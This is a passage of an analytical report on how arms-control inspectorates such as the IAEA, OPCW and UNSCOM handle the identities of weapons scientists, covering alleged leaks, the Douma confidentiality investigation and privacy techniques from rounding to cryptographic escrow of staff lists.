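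| Abdolhamid Minouchehr | None | Head of nuclear engineering at Shahid Beheshti University; papers with Shahriari |
| Ahmadreza Zolfaghari | None | Dean of nuclear engineering at the same university; papers with Shahriari |
| Ali Bakouei Ketrimi | None | Assistant professor; papers on laser crystals and energy storage |

Sanctions alone account for seven of the names. When the United States imposed sanctions on Seddighi Saber in May 2025, weeks before he died, it said that he led an SPND group working on explosives. The UN identified Abbasi-Davani as a senior defence ministry scientist in 2007, three years before he narrowly survived an assassination attempt.

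Israel also got names from the archive, along with records of who had attended particular meetings. Israel did not take the archive until 2018, so it cannot explain the killings of 2010 to 2012. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel's intelligence service gave Amano documents from the archive in mid-2018, and Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA now has all of it. If the names of scientists who died later came from the archive, Israel had them before the IAEA did, which is the reverse of the alleged leak.

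Scientific papers help to explain how three of the four men who were not under sanctions could have been identified. Feghhi, Minouchehr and Zolfaghari had each co-written papers with Shahriari, whom the Institute links to Iran's weapons programme. An analyst who looked up Shahriari's co-authors would have found all three without secret information. Co-authorship is poor evidence of weapons work, since most of what these men published also had civilian uses.

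It is harder to explain from public sources how Bakouei was identified. He published on crystals for lasers and on materials for storing electricity, and neither subject would have drawn attention to him. Unnamed government officials told the Foundation for Defense of Democracies that he specialised in detonating nuclear weapons, but its article appeared on 14 June 2025, after the attacks had started. Someone must have had secret information about him. Israeli spying in Iran seems the most likely source, since Israel managed to remove an archive from Tehran, but nobody outside the governments concerned can rule out others.

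The IAEA did hold some of the eleven names. In April 2012 the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, citing intelligence sources, reported that Seddighi Saber had helped with an experiment at Parchin and that the IAEA knew his identity. A foreign intelligence service had therefore identified him by then, and may well have given his name to the agency.

Israel needed more than names to kill these men. It struck some of them at home or in other residential buildings, which required addresses and some confidence about who would be there that night. Abbasi-Davani died in the building where Tehranchi lived. Safeguards declarations give the locations of nuclear material and research, and the IAEA has no obvious reason to ask for scientists' home addresses. Its files could have helped Israel decide whom to kill, but they are an unlikely source for the men's whereabouts.

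### Inspections after the war

The leaks and the accusation are part of a wider breakdown between Iran and the agency, so their effect is difficult to isolate. On 12 June 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and Iranian officials accused the agency of giving Israel a justification. This charge is about the Board's public vote and does not depend on any leak.

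In the first months after the war, inspectors could reach only one safeguarded nuclear facility, the Bushehr power plant, according to the IAEA (2025). Later that year, Grossi said the agency had carried out about a dozen inspections since the war, but none at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, which the United States had bombed (TRT World, *IAEA*). Almost all inspection work stopped when the second war began on 28 February 2026.

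Inspectors returned to Bushehr in September 2026, the same month the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council. By November, the agency still could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

Iran's stated reasons for keeping inspectors away are about war. It told the agency that inspections could not restart while the United States was threatening its nuclear facilities, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. The AP had obtained this correspondence from another confidential report. Kazem Gharibabadi, who signed the 2021 letter about leaks and is now a deputy foreign minister, said access to the damaged sites would require a permanent end to the war and acceptance of Iran's demands. He did not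 mention confidentiality in the remarks reported in Asharq Al-Awsat's Arabic article *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Distrust over leaks may have hardened Iran's position, but the bombing alone is enough to explain it.

### What the evidence supports

The public evidence does not show that the IAEA gave Israel the names of scientists. The accusation comes from one unnamed official in an intelligence service that was in open conflict with both the agency and Israel. Iran says it has thousands of stolen Israeli documents. It has broadcast identity cards and family photographs from them, but accounts of the released material include no IAEA message naming a scientist. A dated message of that kind that outside experts could examine would considerably strengthen the accusation.

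It is much harder to show that no name ever reached Israel through the agency. The 2011 AP story suggests that diplomats sometimes repeat what Iran tells the IAEA about individuals, and a diplomat who talks to a journalist may also talk to an intelligence officer. Parastoo broke into an agency server, and Iran obtained confidential documents in a way the agency has not explained. Israel's intelligence services are probably at least as capable as Parastoo or Iran. Israel might have used a name obtained in one of these ways to confirm something it already suspected, and neither the scientist's family nor the IAEA would be likely to find out.

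The agency could answer such an accusation more easily if it could prove which names it held and who had opened the files. It logs activity on its safeguards network, so it may have part of that record for recent years. But publishing the record would reveal which scientists it had taken an interest in.

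## Breaches in chemical weapons inspections and in the inspections of Iraq

Two OPCW inspectors shared confidential material about a chemical attack in Syria with people not authorised to see it, and in 2018 Russian intelligence officers tried to break into the organisation's network. Neither case is known to have exposed staff at an inspected site. The inspections of Iraq in the 1990s came closer, because inspectors seized personnel files from a secret nuclear weapons project and governments that supplied inspectors were later accused of using the inspections to gather intelligence.

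### The leaked Douma assessment

In April 2018, dozens of people died in an apparent chlorine attack on Douma, a rebel-held town near Damascus. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission, which investigates reports of chemical attacks in Syria, published its final report on 1 March 2019. In mid-May, the Working Group on Syria, Propaganda and Media, a group of academics who doubted Western accounts of the war, posted on its website an engineering assessment of two gas cylinders found in Douma. The assessment, by OPCW employee Ian Henderson, differed from the final report.

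Henderson suggested that someone had placed the cylinders by hand, whereas the official report implied that they had fallen from the air, according to Al-Bab's *OPCW chief speaks about Douma leaked document* (2019). The difference mattered because the rebels had no aircraft. Fernando Arias, the OPCW's Director-General, said the mission had left out Henderson's assessment because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's remit, SABC News reported.

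Arias opened an investigation in July 2019. Melono (2020), in *Opening Remarks by the OPCW Deputy Director-General*, told governments that two outside investigators had helped her run it. They interviewed 29 people and searched emails and other electronic records. The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) refers to the two former officials under investigation as Inspector A and Inspector B.

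Inspector A wrote the assessment. In July 2018 he approached companies without permission about a study of the cylinders, and the mission's team leader told him to stop contacting outsiders. From August he worked with university professors anyway, and misled them into thinking that the OPCW had officially engaged them. More than a month later, he got written permission from a senior official who did not know about the team leader's instruction. He told that official he would give the university only public material.

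The investigators found that the USB drive he had given the professors held documents and images that the OPCW then classified as Highly Protected, its top class. He had also sent the professors drafts from a personal Gmail account, and he had shown the assessment to at least seven colleagues who did not need to know its contents.

Inspector B left the OPCW in August 2018, six months before the final report. He continued to discuss Highly Protected information about Douma with serving staff, some of whom had no need to know it. As late as August 2019, he was trying to persuade members of the organisation to join his campaign against the report.

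The OPCW found that both men had committed serious breaches, but it did not have enough evidence that either had sent the assessment to the website. Both refused to give evidence, and Inspector A would not identify the colleagues who had seen the document. The OPCW therefore never established who was responsible for the leak that prompted the investigation.

The need-to-know rule was the main one that failed. Despite the controls on copying Highly Protected documents, the files ended up on a USB drive at a university. The permission Inspector A obtained shows another weakness, since one official can approve what another has forbidden if they do not consult each other.

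Restricted access probably protected the witnesses, who had much more to fear from exposure than the engineers did. According to the investigators, Inspector A did not have access to the mission's witness interviews, so he is unlikely to have passed on the witnesses' names.

The OPCW responded by making confidentiality training compulsory for all staff and requiring them to confirm their obligations every year. It also began comparing its confidentiality rules with those of six other international organisations and reviewing its code of conduct. It did not announce a penalty for either man in its report. Both had already left, so it had few penalties available.

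### The inspectors' reply and their identities

Arias said the two men were "not whistle-blowers" but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence", according to the Daily Herald. Henderson had already rejected the whistle-blower label. In January 2020, he spoke by video to a Russian-organised meeting of Security Council members. A summary circulated by the United Nations (2020) records that he still held the OPCW in the highest regard and wanted science and engineering to settle the matter.

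Henderson also said that by July 2018, when the mission released its interim report, the team had serious misgivings about whether a chemical attack had taken place. The OPCW's investigators reported that Inspector B, who helped draft the interim report, had confirmed in writing that he and the other drafters agreed with it. Both men later disputed the OPCW's account of their part in the mission. In April 2020 Syria, the inspected state, sent its own questions about the investigation and asked for them to be published on the OPCW's website (OPCW, 2020).

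The OPCW was investigating two critics of its own work, so its account of their motives deserves some caution. The evidence about the USB drive is stronger because it came from a forensic examination. Whether the men broke the rules does not determine whether they were right about Douma. In January 2023, another OPCW team identified the Syrian armed forces as the perpetrators, according to the OPCW's *Review of the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023).

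The OPCW withheld the inspectors' names from its 2020 report to protect their identities and their right to due process, but eight months earlier Al-Bab had named one of them, Henderson, as the author of the assessment.

The report would probably have identified both men anyway. It gives the months in which each man joined the OPCW, left, returned and left again, and describes their ranks and duties in Damascus. An official with the inspector lists that governments receive could have quickly matched these dates to names, and former colleagues could have identified the men without a list. Journalists later named Inspector B as well.

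The OPCW's breach procedure bars irrelevant private details about staff but has no test for whether the remaining details together would identify someone. The investigators could have left out most of the dates without weakening their findings.

A government can also expose witnesses without leaking anything. Russia presented people it described as witnesses from Douma at a news conference. Al-Bab's *Denying the Obvious* condemns this as a disregard for witness protection. The OPCW's secrecy rules, which cover what a government learns from the OPCW, do not apply to witnesses a government finds itself.

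### The Russian operation in The Hague

On 10 April 2018, four men with Russian diplomatic passports flew from Moscow to Amsterdam. The Dutch authorities identified them as officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Three days later, the men parked a rented car at a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters, with the back of the car towards the building. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Remarks Minister of Defense, 4 October in The Hague*, the boot held equipment for breaking into the OPCW's wifi networks, identifying users and intercepting their log-in data. The equipment was running when Dutch military intelligence intervened and escorted the men out of the country.

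Russia's foreign ministry dismissed the allegations as "big fantasies" (DutchNews.nl, 2018), but the Dutch evidence is strong. The men left their equipment behind, and the Dutch defence ministry also had their rental agreement and a taxi receipt from a street behind a GRU barracks in Moscow. The Dutch ministry said it had stopped the operation before the men could hack the OPCW's systems.

The log-in data would have let the GRU identify OPCW employees as well as open files. An intruder with a stolen password could have read documents under an employee's name, and the OPCW's access log would then have wrongly recorded that employee as the reader.

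Dutch officers noticed the four men during routine counter-intelligence work on 11 April, and a partner service supplied some of the information that revealed their plans. The OPCW's confidentiality rules played little part in stopping the operation. An international body has no intelligence service, so it depends on its host country for counter-intelligence. Members that distrust the host may find this harder to accept.

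The Dutch government then published the officers' names. The Dutch Ministry of Defence explained in *Disruption of a GRU cyber operation in The Hague* (2018) that exposing them would hamper further attempts at international operations, so governments clearly understand that publishing a name can harm someone's career.

The officers had also bought train tickets to Switzerland for 17 April, and one of their laptops showed searches for a laboratory in Spiez that analyses samples for the OPCW. On 14 April, the day after the Dutch intervened, Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, publicly quoted what he said was a confidential report by that laboratory. It concerned the nerve agent used in England against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy.

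The OPCW had refused to disclose which laboratories were working on the Skripal case. Spiez could not comment on Lavrov's claim because its contract with the OPCW required confidentiality, according to The Trench's *Novichok between opinion and fact*. Naming a laboratory makes its staff much easier to find, so Lavrov could put analysts at risk without naming them.

According to Al-Bab, Russia had obtained the report secretly. Article VII of the Convention, as quoted in the OPCW's confidentiality policy, requires states to protect information they receive "in confidence from the Organisation". A government could argue that this requirement does not cover a document it obtained by other means. The Convention's drafters were thinking mainly of governments that mishandle what the OPCW gives them.

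### How often the OPCW records breaches

In 2024, member states made 10 recorded errors in handling confidential information, down from 25 in 2023, according to the OPCW (2025). The fall followed training at regional meetings of the government offices that deal with the OPCW. Ten errors is few for an organisation with 193 member states, but the count leaves out any errors that were not noticed or recorded.

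These figures do not show how often information leaks. A government can mishandle a document without anyone outside seeing it, and a careful leaker may leave no trace. The annual report gives no comparable figure for the Secretariat's staff, and it does not break the errors down by type, so readers cannot tell whether any involved names. The Confidentiality Commission's lack of cases, which the OPCW (2016) confirmed for its first 19 years, does not show how often information leaks either.

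Attempts by outsiders to get in are far more frequent. The OPCW recorded a high volume of phishing and malware attacks in 2024, many of them sophisticated and aimed specifically at its staff. That year it moved to a new internal network and introduced a tool to monitor accounts with special access. It was also still strengthening its headquarters after Kurdish protesters forced their way in on 3 December 2021. The remaining work was expected to cost €6 million.

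According to the same annual report, the OPCW's legal office acts as Personal Data Protection Officer and takes questions and requests, including from outside the organisation, about personal data that the Secretariat processes. A chemist who wanted to know whether the OPCW held her name could presumably write to that office, but the report does not explain what she would be entitled to learn or whether she could have her name removed.

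### The personnel files in Baghdad

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. The IAEA ran the nuclear inspections with help from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which dealt with the other weapons.

On 23 September 1991, a team led by David Kay, an American working for the IAEA, entered a building in Baghdad and found documents about a secret nuclear weapons programme. Iraqi officials took the documents and later returned only some. At a second building the next day, the inspectors refused to give up the papers they had collected. The Iraqis would not let them leave with the papers, and the inspectors spent four days in the car park.

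The papers included personnel records from the weapons project. Iraq objected that the names could reach Israel, which might have the scientists killed, and accused Kay of working for American intelligence. The fear for the scientists was plausible, because Yahya El-Mashad, an Egyptian nuclear scientist who worked for Iraq, was murdered in a Paris hotel in 1980, and many people suspected Israel. But the files were also evidence of a programme that Iraq denied having, so Iraq had a strong reason to keep them from the inspectors even if nobody on the list was in danger.

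The inspectors had good reasons to want the names. Staff records can show how large a project is, which skills it needs, and whom inspectors should question. Records from a weapons project can also show that a scientist with an apparently civilian job has been working on the project.

Resolution 707, which the Security Council had adopted in August, required Iraq to give the inspectors immediate and unrestricted access to any records they wished to inspect. But it contained no rule on how inspectors should protect the names in those records, or on which governments could see them. Iraq was therefore being asked to trust the inspectors with the names, although it had just called their leader a spy.

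The stand-off ended on 28 September, when the inspectors left with the documents after agreeing to make an inventory with Iraqi officials. The inventory showed which files the inspectors had taken, so Iraq could in principle have warned the people named in them, but the inventory did not control who read the files afterwards.

### Intelligence and UNSCOM

UNSCOM had few permanent staff. Governments lent it most of its inspectors and usually kept paying them, and some came from defence ministries or intelligence agencies. UNSCOM also relied on governments for equipment and information. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who resigned in August 1998, disclosed that he had carried U-2 photographs to Israel for analysis.

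By the mid-1990s, UNSCOM suspected that the security services protecting Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, were also hiding weapons documents. Inspectors began using radio scanners to listen to those services during inspections, and they relied on governments to decode the recordings. This was a reasonable way to look for hidden weapons, but the recordings would have been just as useful to anyone who wanted to overthrow or kill Hussein, because the men suspected of moving the documents also guarded him.

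In January 1999, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that the United States had used this operation to spy on the Iraqi government. In March, the Post reported that American technicians had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras. According to the newspaper, the equipment intercepted Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge.

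Richard Butler, then chairman of UNSCOM, denied that the commission had spied for any government and said it had accepted outside help only to disarm Iraq. The US State Department denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. But unnamed American officials told newspapers that American spies had worked under cover on inspection teams. Rolf Ekéus, Butler's predecessor, told Swedish radio in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use inspections for their own purposes. He said the Americans had wanted information on Saddam Hussein's movements, which had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task.

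Nobody seriously disputes that inspectors eavesdropped on Iraqi security services with the help of governments, but there is disagreement about whether the United States used the inspections for purposes other than disarmament. Ekéus's account is fairly strong evidence that it did, because he had run UNSCOM for six years and had little reason to discredit his own work. The claim about the hidden equipment is less certain because it depends mainly on unnamed sources.

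The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998, hours after the inspectors left. Their targets included buildings used by the security services that UNSCOM had been studying. Both governments had other sources of intelligence, so the choice of targets does not prove that they relied on UNSCOM's information.

UNSCOM had no effective way to stop its inspectors from sharing information with the governments that employed them. An inspector on loan might have followed every rule for storing documents and still reported to his own government when he got home. Resolution 1284 replaced UNSCOM with a new commission in December 1999 and required the new commission's inspectors to be international civil servants. The UN Charter forbids such staff to take instructions from governments. Hans Blix, who headed the new commission, also insisted that governments could give it intelligence but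 should get none in return.

The new commission had a stronger right to names than UNSCOM. Under Resolution 1441 of November 2002, Iraq had to name everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on its nuclear, chemical, biological and missile programmes. Blix told the Security Council in January 2003 that Iraq had supplied about 400 names for the programmes his commission covered, and had since added about 80. UNSCOM had known of more than 3,500 people connected with those programmes, through interviews, documents and other sources. Blix could see from UNSCOM's records how incomplete Iraq's list was. With so many names, the records would also have been very useful to a foreign intelligence service.

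Resolution 1441 also let inspectors interview people without Iraqi officials present. Blix's commission had asked 11 people for such interviews by then, and none had agreed to speak entirely in private. Their distrust of the inspectors after UNSCOM may have contributed, but fear of their own government is a simpler explanation.

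## Declaring roles and totals instead of names

The Security Council made Iraq name its weapons scientists because it suspected Iraq of hiding entire programmes. States that are less suspicious of each other can ask for less detail about personnel. In a role-based declaration, a state lists positions, such as "senior chemist, unit 4", or coded identifiers instead of names. In an aggregated declaration, it gives only totals, such as 17 scientists and 41 technicians.

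Totals let a verifier judge how big a programme is. Inspectors can compare the declared number with the desks and laboratory space on site, check it against an agreed limit, and see whether it has grown since the year before. They cannot tell whether the 17 scientists are the same people as last year, or whether some also work elsewhere.

A list of positions lets inspectors check whether the jobs fit the declared work. If a vaccine plant has a post for a specialist in spraying bacteria, inspectors can ask why. They can also interview whoever holds the post without recording a name. If each person has a permanent code, inspectors can also track people from one site to another.

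### Staff numbers in biological weapons control

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate. Instead, its members have since 1987 exchanged annual forms, called confidence-building measures, on subjects such as high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and biological defence programmes. Daniel Feakes, who heads the UN office that supports the Convention, told governments in August 2025 that the forms were neither declarations nor a substitute for verification, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2025).

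The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015) includes a form on biological defence in which governments report staff numbers. For each main facility, they give the total and break it down into military and civilian staff, and separately into scientists, engineers, technicians and support staff. They also list the scientific disciplines and the approximate number of contractors. None of this requires names, but the form also requires a list of the facility's public papers from the past 12 months, with their authors' names.

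The guide includes an example adapted from a German return. In 2011, the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology, a military laboratory in Munich, had 65 staff, 41 military and 24 civilian. There were 21 scientists, 38 technicians and 6 administrative and support staff. The scientists covered nine disciplines, from virology to epidemiology. If each scientist belonged to only one, at least one discipline had no more than two people, because nine groups of three would need 27. The return also lists papers on anthrax, tick-borne encephalitis and other diseases, with the authors' names. A reader who looked up the authors' employers and subjects could probably identify several of the 21 scientists.

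These scientists had chosen to publish, and the forms are meant to show openness, not to hide staff. A treaty that adapted the forms to protect people would have to drop the list of papers or keep it separate from the staff figures.

Each member state nominates a contact point for the Convention. Where staff change often, the guide suggests naming an office, such as "Director, WMD Section", instead of a person. The suggestion is for convenience, so it protects the official's identity only incidentally, and a director's name is usually easy to find anyway.

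Many governments do not fill in the forms. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) gives 106 returns for 2023 and 113 for 2024. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) reports that 108 of the 189 member states had submitted that year's return by 12 September 2025. Feakes said that 35 had never submitted one, down from 62 in 2020. Governments that do submit a return may give no new staff figures, because they can answer "nothing new to declare" and cite an earlier year.

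The officials who prepare returns seldom read those of other countries. When Feakes's office polled about 60 of them at a workshop in late 2024, only 7 per cent said they regularly did, and 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. Foreign intelligence services probably read the returns more carefully. About 35 per cent of the 2025 returns were open to the public, and only member governments could see the rest.

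The forms therefore show that some governments will exchange staff totals, but not that anyone can verify those totals. More detail would make the forms more useful, but delegates warned in August 2025 that a heavier reporting burden would probably lead to fewer returns, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). A year later, they provisionally agreed a text that balances changes to the forms against other voluntary measures. Their working group holds its last session in December 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

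### Troop numbers in Europe

Agreements on conventional forces come closer to verified totals, because inspectors can visit the units. In 1992, NATO members and states of the former Soviet bloc agreed to limit their land-based military personnel in Europe. The *Concluding Act of the Negotiation on Personnel Strength of Conventional Armed Forces*, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, caps Russia at 1,450,000 personnel and Luxembourg at 900. The agreement is a political commitment and is not legally binding.

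Once the limits took effect, each state was to send the others its figures every December. For most land forces, these included the number of people in each unit down to brigade or regiment, with the unit's designation and location. For central headquarters, states only had to give a single national total. They reported "peacetime authorized personnel strength", the number of people a unit is supposed to have, which only approximates the number serving. They also had to give 42 days' notice before permanently adding 1,000 or more people to a brigade or regiment.

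Inspectors could check these figures on site. The inspected state told them how many people were serving in the declared units there and explained any difference from the last exchange. Inspectors could also ask whether a building was a barracks or a mess hall, presumably to estimate how many people lived and ate there. The procedure required no list of names. But Greco noted that under the related treaty on conventional forces, the inspected state could designate "sensitive points" and keep inspectors out of them, so a count might be incomplete.

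The 1992 agreement was to last as long as that treaty, which Russia left in 2023. The *Vienna Document 2011 on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2011), which covers the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), opens with a similar exchange. An earlier edition, published online by CVCE (2005), requires members to declare the authorised strength, main weapons and exact headquarters location of each land combat unit down to brigade or regiment.

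These exchanges can fail when states most need them. On 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania invoked the Vienna Document to ask Belarus for total numbers of troops and tanks, according to the online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. Russia refused to let Latvia inspect two Russian regions, citing the pandemic.

Troop totals endanger few individual soldiers, because a brigade has thousands of members and one soldier's departure goes unnoticed. A weapons laboratory may have only a few dozen staff, so its totals can reveal much more about each of them.

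### How a total can identify someone

Suppose a state declares a laboratory with 60 staff: 41 technicians, 17 biologists and 2 aerosol specialists. A foreign intelligence service would most like to find the two specialists, so the state deletes the 2 from its declaration. Readers can still recover it by subtraction, because 60 − 41 − 17 = 2. The state must also hide a second figure, such as the 17, so that readers can work out only that the two groups add up to 19.

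Even then, readers may be able to guess the missing number. If they know that the state hides only groups smaller than five, plus one other group to prevent subtraction, they can infer that one of the two hidden groups has between one and four members. If they also know that aerosol specialists are rare, they can infer that the aerosol group is the small one.

The risk grows when a state divides the same people in two ways, as in the biological weapons forms. The German return did not give the number of military technicians, but it listed 38 technicians and only 24 civilians in the whole institute, so at least 14 technicians must have been military.

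A full breakdown gives readers more ways to recover a hidden figure. Suppose that the 60 staff divide like this:

| | Technicians | Biologists | Aerosol specialists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 18 | 6 | 1 | 25 |
| Civilian | 23 | 11 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 41 | 17 | 2 | 60 |

If the state hides only the figure for the one military aerosol specialist, readers can recover it from its row (25 − 18 − 6) or its column (2 − 1). The state therefore has to hide another figure in the same row, another in the same column, and a fourth so that readers can't work out those two. Here it would hide the military and civilian figures for both biologists and specialists. The bottom row would still show that the laboratory has two specialists, so the state would have to hide that total too, along with the total for biologists.

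A small number can identify someone only when a reader already has a few candidates, perhaps from conference programmes or scientific papers. Declarations about large groups can also reveal information about individuals. If a state declares that all 17 biologists are military, anyone who meets one of them knows that he or she works for the armed forces, and the same would be true of a larger group.

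Comparing successive reports can identify people whom a single report would not. Suppose the laboratory reports every month, and in March its total staff falls from 60 to 59 and its aerosol specialists from 2 to 1. If only one well-known aerosol researcher in the country resigned that month, readers can conclude that she had worked at the laboratory as an aerosol specialist. They also know that only one such specialist remains there, which makes that person easier to find. If a replacement had started in the same month, neither number would have changed.

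Two overlapping reports cause the same problem. If one covers a whole site and the other covers everything except a small team, a reader can subtract one total from the other to get the size of the team.

### Blurring the figures

Census offices have the same difficulty with tables about small towns, and their usual remedies would also work for staff declarations, but each remedy also hides some information from the verifier.

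The simplest safeguard is a minimum group size. If no group in a declaration may have fewer than five members, the state has to merge the two specialists with the 17 biologists and declare 19 scientists. No figure is missing, so readers can no longer work one out by subtraction. But the smallest group may be the most important one in a weapons programme. If the state hired ten more aerosol specialists, the verifier would see only that the laboratory now had 29 scientists. Wider job categories have the same drawback, because they conceal rare skills that inspectors may be looking for.

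Rounding to the nearest five turns 41, 17 and 2 into 40, 15 and 0. This works only if the state rounds the total too. If readers know that the exact total is 60, only three combinations fit the rounded figures: 41, 17 and 2; 42, 16 and 2; or 42, 17 and 1. If they know only that the total rounds to 60, 19 combinations fit, and readers cannot tell whether the laboratory has two specialists, one or none.

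Rounded totals can still reveal exact staff numbers over time. If totals are rounded to the nearest five, a laboratory that grows from 62 to 63 staff changes its declared total from 60 to 65. A reader who knows that it gained only one person that month can then work out the exact number. Rounding also makes limits harder to enforce, because a laboratory with 62 staff appears to comply with a treaty limit of 60.

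Less frequent reporting protects people because several employees usually join and leave in a year, so the net change no longer identifies any one of them. But the verifier also learns of changes later. Under the biological weapons arrangements, governments report each year's activities by 15 April of the following year, so a team that starts work in early January can go unreported for 15 months.

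Another remedy is to declare authorised strength, as in the European troop agreement, although its negotiators were probably not thinking of privacy. Authorised strength is the number of posts rather than people, so it stays the same when someone resigns. Inspectors can learn the actual number of people when they visit. A treaty covering small teams could copy this, but it would need to keep the actual number out of the inspection report, where the troop agreement requires inspectors to record it. It would also need to limit vacancies, because a state could otherwise declare many empty posts and fill them later without changing its total.

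### Lists of jobs and codes

A state that declares posts instead of people could also list each post, for example as "post 14, corrosion engineer, unit 4". The list stays correct when a new person takes the job, and inspectors can check whether the plant needs such an engineer. But the list would not reveal a link between two supposedly unconnected plants where OPCW teams might meet the same specialist in corrosive gases. Inspectors would see a post at each plant without knowing that the same woman held both.

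A code that stayed with her would reveal the connection. Her government could give her a random number, say 4471, and record it next to her name in a table called the key. Her entry in the first plant's declaration would read "4471, corrosion engineer, unit 4". Two years later, the pesticide factory's list would also include 4471. The OPCW could find the match by computer and ask the government why the plants shared an engineer, without learning her name.

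The number has to be random. If the government calculated it from her name, anyone who knew the formula could apply it to a list of the country's chemists and look for 4471.

Inspectors also need to know that each code belongs to a real person in the declared job. They could choose some codes at random, ask to meet the people those codes represent, and look at their identity papers without copying them. If 3 of the 60 codes at a site were false, checking 10 would give about a 43 per cent chance of catching at least one. Checking 30 would raise the chance to 88 per cent, but the inspectors would then have seen half the names.

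Existing confidentiality rules are only a partial model. The OPCW's coding system applies to facilities, not people. Negotiators drafted a similar rule for a proposed biological weapons protocol, but their talks collapsed in 2001. *Article IV* (Pearson and Sims, 2000) reproduces the draft, which would have required the new organisation to store confidential information in a form that did not directly identify the facility. Possible harm to individuals was a factor in how information would be classified, but the coding rule did not mention individuals.

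### Who should hold the key

If the specialist's government holds the key, foreign governments cannot steal her name from the inspectorate. But her government can cheat by giving her a second code at the pesticide factory. Random checks might not reveal this, because her papers would match the code at each site. To detect the second code, inspectors would have to recognise her or compare photographs or fingerprints, which are also personnel information.

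If the inspectorate holds the key, it can check whether anyone has two codes. But it then also has everyone's name, and a thief who copied the key could decode every list that any plant had filed. This could expose the careers of everyone in the programme, whereas a leaked staff list exposes only the people at one plant.

A neutral organisation could hold the key and tell inspectors only whether two entries belong to the same person. Both sides would have to trust it, and it would be as tempting a target as the inspectorate. Cryptographic sealing could at least show whether someone had later changed the key, whoever holds it.

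### Recognising the person behind a code

A person listed under a code can still be identified from the other facts in the record. Suppose a reader knows that person 4471 was a corrosion engineer at a particular chemical plant until June and joined a pesticide factory in July. The job title might narrow the country's chemists and engineers to a few dozen, the plant to two or three, and the dates to one. A professional networking site might then supply the name. The OPCW made a similar mistake in its report on the Douma leak, when it withheld two inspectors' names but gave the months they joined and left.

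A lasting code makes recognition more harmful. Once a reader has connected one entry with the engineer, the reader can identify every other entry for 4471 as hers, including jobs she has never mentioned in public. A new code at each site would prevent this, but it would also prevent inspectors from linking the same person's entries at different sites. The government could instead change all the codes every few years. Inspectors could then link only entries made between changes, and the specialist's appearances, two years apart, might not fall within the same period.

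Vaguer entries are a better compromise for most people. The state could write "engineer" instead of "corrosion engineer", and give the year instead of the month. The code would still match, so inspectors could see that someone linked the two plants and then ask for more detail about that person. Vaguer entries would not protect the head of a programme or the only specialist in a subject, because even a vague description may fit nobody else.

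Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member government can ask for another's declarations, so a coded staff list in a declaration could reach more than 190 governments. It would be safer to give the codes only to the Secretariat and send governments rounded totals. But governments would then have to trust the Secretariat when it reported that two sites shared staff, and the accused state would probably demand to see the evidence.

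## Sealed and escrowed lists of names

Even a coded staff list puts a record of every employee in the inspectorate's files, where an intruder can copy it. In an escrowed declaration, the state commits to a full list of names at the start but reveals all or part of it only under agreed conditions. In the simplest version, the state keeps the names and gives the inspectorate only a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from the list that hides its contents but exposes any later change.

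The technique comes from proposals for counting weapons. Richard Garwin suggested in 1990 that NATO and the Soviet Union use commitments to declare their conventional forces in Europe, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) applied the idea to warhead stocks, which most states were reluctant to declare. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposed a scheme for talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of the country's nuclear sites, but North Korea had reason to fear that it would serve as a list of targets. A government asked to name its weapons scientists could fear that those names would be used the same way.

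### How a state seals a list

The scheme relies on a hash function, a public formula that turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and a small change in the text gives a very different one. With a modern hash function, nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the text, or to find two texts with the same hash. A state that hands over a hash of its staff list therefore can't later replace the list without detection.

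If the state hashed the whole list as a single block, it would have to reveal every name to prove that any one of them was on it. Philippe and colleagues avoid this with a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs. Suppose the list has four people. The state hashes each entry, then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, and then hashes those two results into a top hash. To open the fourth entry later, it hands over the text of that entry, the hash of the third entry and the combined hash of the first two. The inspectors repeat the calculation. If they get the same top hash, the fourth entry was on the original list and its text has not changed.

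For a staff list, the procedure would run like this:

1. The inspectorate sends the state a new random number. Its presence in the entries will later prove that the state sealed the list after receiving it.
2. For each employee, the state writes an entry with the person's name, job and site. It adds the inspectorate's number and a secret random value of its own, and hashes the result.
3. The state combines the hashes into a top hash, signs it and gives it to the inspectorate.
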